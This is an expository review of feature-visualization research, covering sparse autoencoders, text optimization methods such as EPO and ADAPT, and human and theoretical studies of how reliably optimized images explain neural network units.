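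The autoencoder also split up some neurons. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Another neuron, number 359, responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected the third was an autoencoder error. When she trained other autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger, as expected if she was right. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and does not show how common such results are.

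She also found an error in the Lucent library. Its copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalization step slightly differently from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. Images optimized on an uncorrected copy therefore come from a different network than the one studied in the circuits research.

Sparse autoencoders do not always make the images easy to read. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found the optimized images very abstract. He relied on dataset examples to interpret them, and the images and examples agreed more often than not.

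Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared channels and autoencoder features in one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Images for one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Images for autoencoder features were more consistent, showing human figures, roses or cables, for example. One feature produced diagonal strokes from top left to bottom right. Its dataset examples shared no object or texture, only a diagonal composition that would have been hard to notice without the optimized images.

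The comparison favours autoencoder features, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers judged the images by eye, show selected examples, and used different regularization for the two kinds of unit. Regularization clearly affected the images, since one feature gave a muddy texture with mild settings and cables with stronger ones. The researchers preferred the cables because they matched the dataset examples.

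The premise that the image starts as noise also doesn't hold for this method. Every run from a random start ended in noise, so the researchers started with a picture that Stable Diffusion had made while they artificially amplified the unit. Anything in the final image could in principle come from that starting picture. This is unlikely for the diagonal feature, because the starting pictures showed no consistent diagonal structure.

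### Feature visualization for text

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so a program can't adjust them in small steps the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a program can follow the gradient on those numbers. But the result usually matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can remove the activation.

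Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, use the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), starts with eight random texts of 12 tokens. For each position, it picks the 512 tokens that the gradient rates as most promising. It makes 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced, and runs the model on all of them. It then keeps the variants with the highest values of

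f(t) − λ · H(t)

where *f(t)* is the unit's activation on the text *t*, and *H(t)* measures how surprising a language model finds the text on average. The second term works like regularization in images, because it keeps the text from turning into gibberish. EPO uses eight values of λ at once, so the researcher gets a range from readable texts to strange ones with higher activations.

One neuron in the model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". EPO showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which would be hard to find in ordinary text. The texts EPO produced had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best equally fluent examples from 500 million tokens of training data. But the results depended heavily on the starting text, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs. The neuron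 also responds to many unrelated texts at activations below 5, which someone looking only at the strongest texts would miss.

Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with a search for dataset examples on 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached the highest activations when the text could be gibberish, but a search through 100 million tokens did slightly better when the text had to be reasonably fluent.

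In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) found that the gradient is a poor guide to which token to swap. Among swaps that raised the activation, those the gradient rated highest were hardly more common than lower-rated ones, although they included more of the largest improvements. Their method therefore first builds texts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then alternates at random between swaps based on the gradient and swaps based on the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of texts separate so that they do not all converge on the same phrase.

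ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO on 78.6% of 486 sparse autoencoder features from the model Gemma 2 2B. The comparison measures only activation, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because EPO also optimizes for fluency.

Cardoso and colleagues also had three raters, one of them an author, score texts for 60 features from 1 (no recognizable pattern) to 5 (an obvious match with the dataset examples). ADAPT's texts scored higher than those from a simpler method based on gradient swaps. With the simpler method, texts that activated a feature more than its strongest dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable, and penalizing unusual text made no clear difference to the ratings. The raters could see an explanation of each feature and its dataset examples, so their scores show that they could recognize a known feature in an optimized text, which is easier than working out an unknown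 one.

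## How far optimized images can be trusted

If an optimized image shows what a unit detects, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test this on units inside a network. It compared images made with the 2017 method to dataset examples, which it included only as a baseline.

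### Choosing between two photographs

Each participant saw two photographs, one from among those that activate a channel of InceptionV1 most and one from among those that activate it least, and had to pick the one that activates it more. To help them choose, they had reference images for the same channel, either all optimized or all photographs. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a follow-up.

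People chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with photographs from the dataset. Guessing gives 50%, and people without reference images did little better, so optimized images do carry information about a unit. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs still worked better than optimized images when participants knew about neural networks, and when the channels were picked for being easy to interpret. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image, which is all that many articles print for a unit, accuracy fell to 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs.

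This design favours dataset examples, because the reference and test photographs come from the same extremes of the same collection. If a unit detects hulls and every hull in the collection is on water, a participant who wrongly concludes that the unit detects water will still pick the right photograph. Participants can therefore succeed by noticing things that accompany a feature, which optimization should remove.

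Borowski and colleagues also made the test as easy as they could. They used only the most extreme photographs because they wanted to know the best performance people could reach.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that should suit optimized images better. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. In one copy, the square sat where it lowered the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. For example, they might need to know whether a unit responds to hulls or to water, not just that the two appear together.

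The study had 323 online participants. Those without reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because people can guess that a square over the main object matters more than one over the sky. Optimized images raised this to 67–68%. The alternatives raised it to 66–67%, a difference well within the margin of error. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and got a similar pattern of results.

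One alternative combined five dataset examples with four optimized images, which is close to how researchers use the two in practice. The combination did no better than either kind alone.

These results don't refute the causal argument for optimization. An optimized image may contain only things that activate the unit, but people may be unable to read it well enough to use that. The squares were also large, at 90 by 90 pixels, so one square could hide both the hull and the water around it. Still, the experiment found no practical advantage for optimized images in telling what activates a unit from what only appears alongside it, and it should have had some chance of finding one if it existed.

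### Other networks and harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the task again, with two different photographs, in a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They tested 767 units from nine networks with more than 1,900 online participants. Participants scored about 80% with dataset examples and did worse with optimized images in every network where the researchers tried both. The researchers made no optimized images for the two vision transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted method.

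Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to interpret. With optimized images, scores even tended to fall as the networks became more accurate. Optimized images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, though far less than photographs did. This fits the idea that adversarial examples and the noise in optimized images have a common source.

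The most damaging result came when the researchers replaced the most strongly activating test photographs for two versions of ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do. People's scores dropped sharply with dataset examples and fell close to chance with optimized images. The researchers checked whether these photographs might belong to a separate group that activates the unit for some other reason, but the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a second group.

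All these experiments used images made with the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues tested MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency, on a version of the task with covered photographs. They analysed answers from 174 people about 19 classes in three networks. The 2017 method gave no significant improvement over having no images, whereas MACO roughly doubled the odds of a right answer. MACO without its mask, which fades out unimportant areas, multiplied the odds by about 2.5. That would raise a 60% success rate to about 79%.

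This is good evidence that the method of optimization matters, but it has limits:

- The units were outputs for classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli", which are easier to recognize than most features inside a network.
- No group saw dataset examples, so the study can't show whether MACO would beat them.
- The result depends on where the squares go. In a pilot with the 2021 placement, people without any reference images were already right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. Fel and colleagues then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same one.

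The third point also means that percentages from different studies of this kind are not comparable.

### Clear images can still be wrong

Other studies have asked people how clear an image is, which is easier to measure than whether it helps them predict anything. Görgün and colleagues gave 58 people three tasks to evaluate VITAL, the method that matches the activations of real images:

1. Participants saw a class name and an image, and rated from 1 to 5 how well they fitted.
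2. They rated how closely an image for an inner neuron resembled the pieces of photographs that activate the neuron most.
3. They described an image in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name.

VITAL did best on all three tasks. On the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 above those of the other methods, and its 5th-percentile score was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

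The first task reveals the answer, as the researchers acknowledge. The second favours VITAL, because VITAL works from the same kind of photograph pieces that participants used for comparison. The third is the most convincing, since participants had to work out the content themselves, but it only works for classes, where the right answer is known in advance. Görgün and colleagues also ran a test modelled on the one with covered photographs, and report that VITAL did best there too.

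Ratings can't identify images that are clear but show the wrong thing. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes this as a conflict between two aims, because images that activate a feature very strongly may drift towards noise, while images that look very natural may show little of the feature. The paper's EnergyDPS method samples images with a diffusion model and is meant to balance the two. The paper used four human and two AI raters, too few to establish how well people in general can interpret the results.

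### Does the network treat them like photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the network itself instead of testing people. If an optimized image for "cat" explains how InceptionV1 recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

To check this, they made ten optimized images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation *r* between the activations for two images. It is 1 if both images put the layer's neurons in the same order from least to most active, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then placed the optimized images on a scale between two kinds of photograph:

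similarity = (r_optimized − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here *r_optimized* compares an optimized image with photographs of its class, *r_same* compares photographs of the same class, and *r_different* compares photographs of different classes. For example, values of 0.22, 0.40 and 0.20 would give a similarity of 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. A good optimized image should score close to 1, and an image unrelated to the class close to 0.

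The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, where an optimized image of a cat resembled photographs of cats only about as much as a photograph of an aeroplane would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues found that, in much of the middle of the network, units respond differently to optimized images than to photographs. Some difference might be expected, since optimized images are partly meant to leave out context, such as a sofa or garden in the background. Geirhos and colleagues accept that early layers, which respond to edges and colours, may reasonably differ. But the middle and late layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, so if an optimized image shows a cat's ears and paws, the units for ears and paws should respond as they do to a photograph.

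A reviewer raised the related objection that the network may process optimized images differently because they are unlike its training data. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than optimized images resembled photographs of their class. The degree of unfamiliarity in these photographs is therefore not enough to explain the result. Optimized images may be much further from the training data, but that would hardly make them a better guide to how the network handles photographs.

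The check covers only class outputs in one network, and it compares neurons position by position, so an image with the right features in unusual places may score too low. Passing it would also prove little. As the researchers point out, if a unit detects grass and its optimized image shows cows on grass, the image could pass and the mistake could go unnoticed. VITAL would also have an advantage on this check, because it optimizes images to match the activations that photographs produce.

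### What a maximum reveals about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what an optimized image could guarantee if the optimization worked perfectly. Let *f(x)* be a unit's activation for an image *x*, ranging from *f_min* to *f_max*. Suppose someone knows both values and one image that produces each, and uses any rule they like to predict *f* for all other images. The theorem states that for every unit there is another with the same extremes for which the prediction is wrong somewhere by at least

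(f_max − f_min) / 2

Always guessing the value halfway between a unit's extremes never gives a larger error than this. So without further knowledge of the unit, knowing the extremes doesn't guarantee a smaller error than that guess.

Two functions of a single number *x* between 0 and 1 show why:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both *f* and *g* have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1. But at *x* = 0.5, *f* is about 0.001 and *g* is about 0.999. If we knew only the extremes and guessed that the value there was 0.5, we would be off by about 0.499 for either function, and any other guess would be further off for one of them. If *x* measures how clearly a feature is present, *f* is like a unit that responds only to near-perfect examples and *g* is like a unit that responds to almost any trace of it, yet their optimized images would be identical.

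The theorem holds for functions that neural networks can compute, and even for functions that only ever rise. A second theorem shows that the extremes don't guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether a given image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Very simple functions, such as straight lines in one variable, are exceptions. For the easier question, so are functions that can change only slowly.

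Optimized images can be ambiguous even for a unit that computes a weighted sum of two pixels. Suppose the pixels x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and one unit computes x₁ while another computes 1 − x₂. An image with the first pixel white and the second black maximizes both units, and the reverse minimizes both. But if both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

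In this example, feature visualization would do better in practice than the theorem implies. If optimization started from grey, the gradient would lighten only the first pixel for one unit and darken only the second for the other, so the two optimized images would differ. The theorem covers only the extremes, not the path from the starting image. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make functions of this kind predictable.

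The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees a large error for some possible input, which need not be a photograph. The researchers leave open how often training produces units that mislead in this way. People's above-chance scores are consistent with the theorem, because many trained units may behave roughly as people expect, but an optimized image doesn't show whether its unit is one of them.

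The researchers found preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. They started from strongly activating photographs, followed the gradient, and measured how much it turned between the first steps. Among 84 units of InceptionV1, those with less turning tended to have higher scores from human participants (the rank correlation between angle and score was −0.36). A second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no such relation.

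Researchers seldom rely on optimized images alone, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that adding dataset examples doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem extends to them too. The theorem doesn't apply to an explanation that reconstructs a unit from its weights, as in the work on curve detectors, because the weights together determine the unit's activation for every input. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

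Whoever controls a network can alter its optimized images while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged, so the images are unreliable for audits by outsiders.

### Tests on living neurons

Experiments on animals give more reason to trust optimized images. Two groups fitted models to recordings from visual cortex, used the models to optimize images, and showed the images to the animals. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this with monkeys in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), and Walker, Sinz and colleagues did it with mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). The images drove the recorded neurons strongly in both studies, and in the monkeys they could push activity above the levels that natural images produced.

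Activating a living neuron is a harder test than activating a unit in InceptionV1, where the program measures the activation it is raising. The neuron is not part of the model, so an image that merely exploited a quirk of the model would probably not have activated it. The experiments therefore show that optimized images can capture something real about a neuron that the model only approximates. But an image can produce a very strong response and still be a poor guide to how the neuron responds to ordinary scenes, and the human participants failed when they had to predict responses to less extreme photographs.

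A strong response to an optimized image can be a reason for caution, because it may put the unit in a state that it never reaches in normal use. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images usually activate units substantially more than any photograph does. Bladon and Bent's face images had about four times the predicted response to a photograph.

How far an optimized image's activation exceeds the natural range depends on the network and the method. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the gap in activation between optimized images and photographs was smaller, and some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its optimized image did. In Görgün and colleagues' comparison of inner neurons, images from the Fourier method and MACO usually produced lower activations than the photographs that activated the neurons most. Anyone who publishes an optimized image can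 check this by running it and the unit's dataset examples through the network and reporting both activations.
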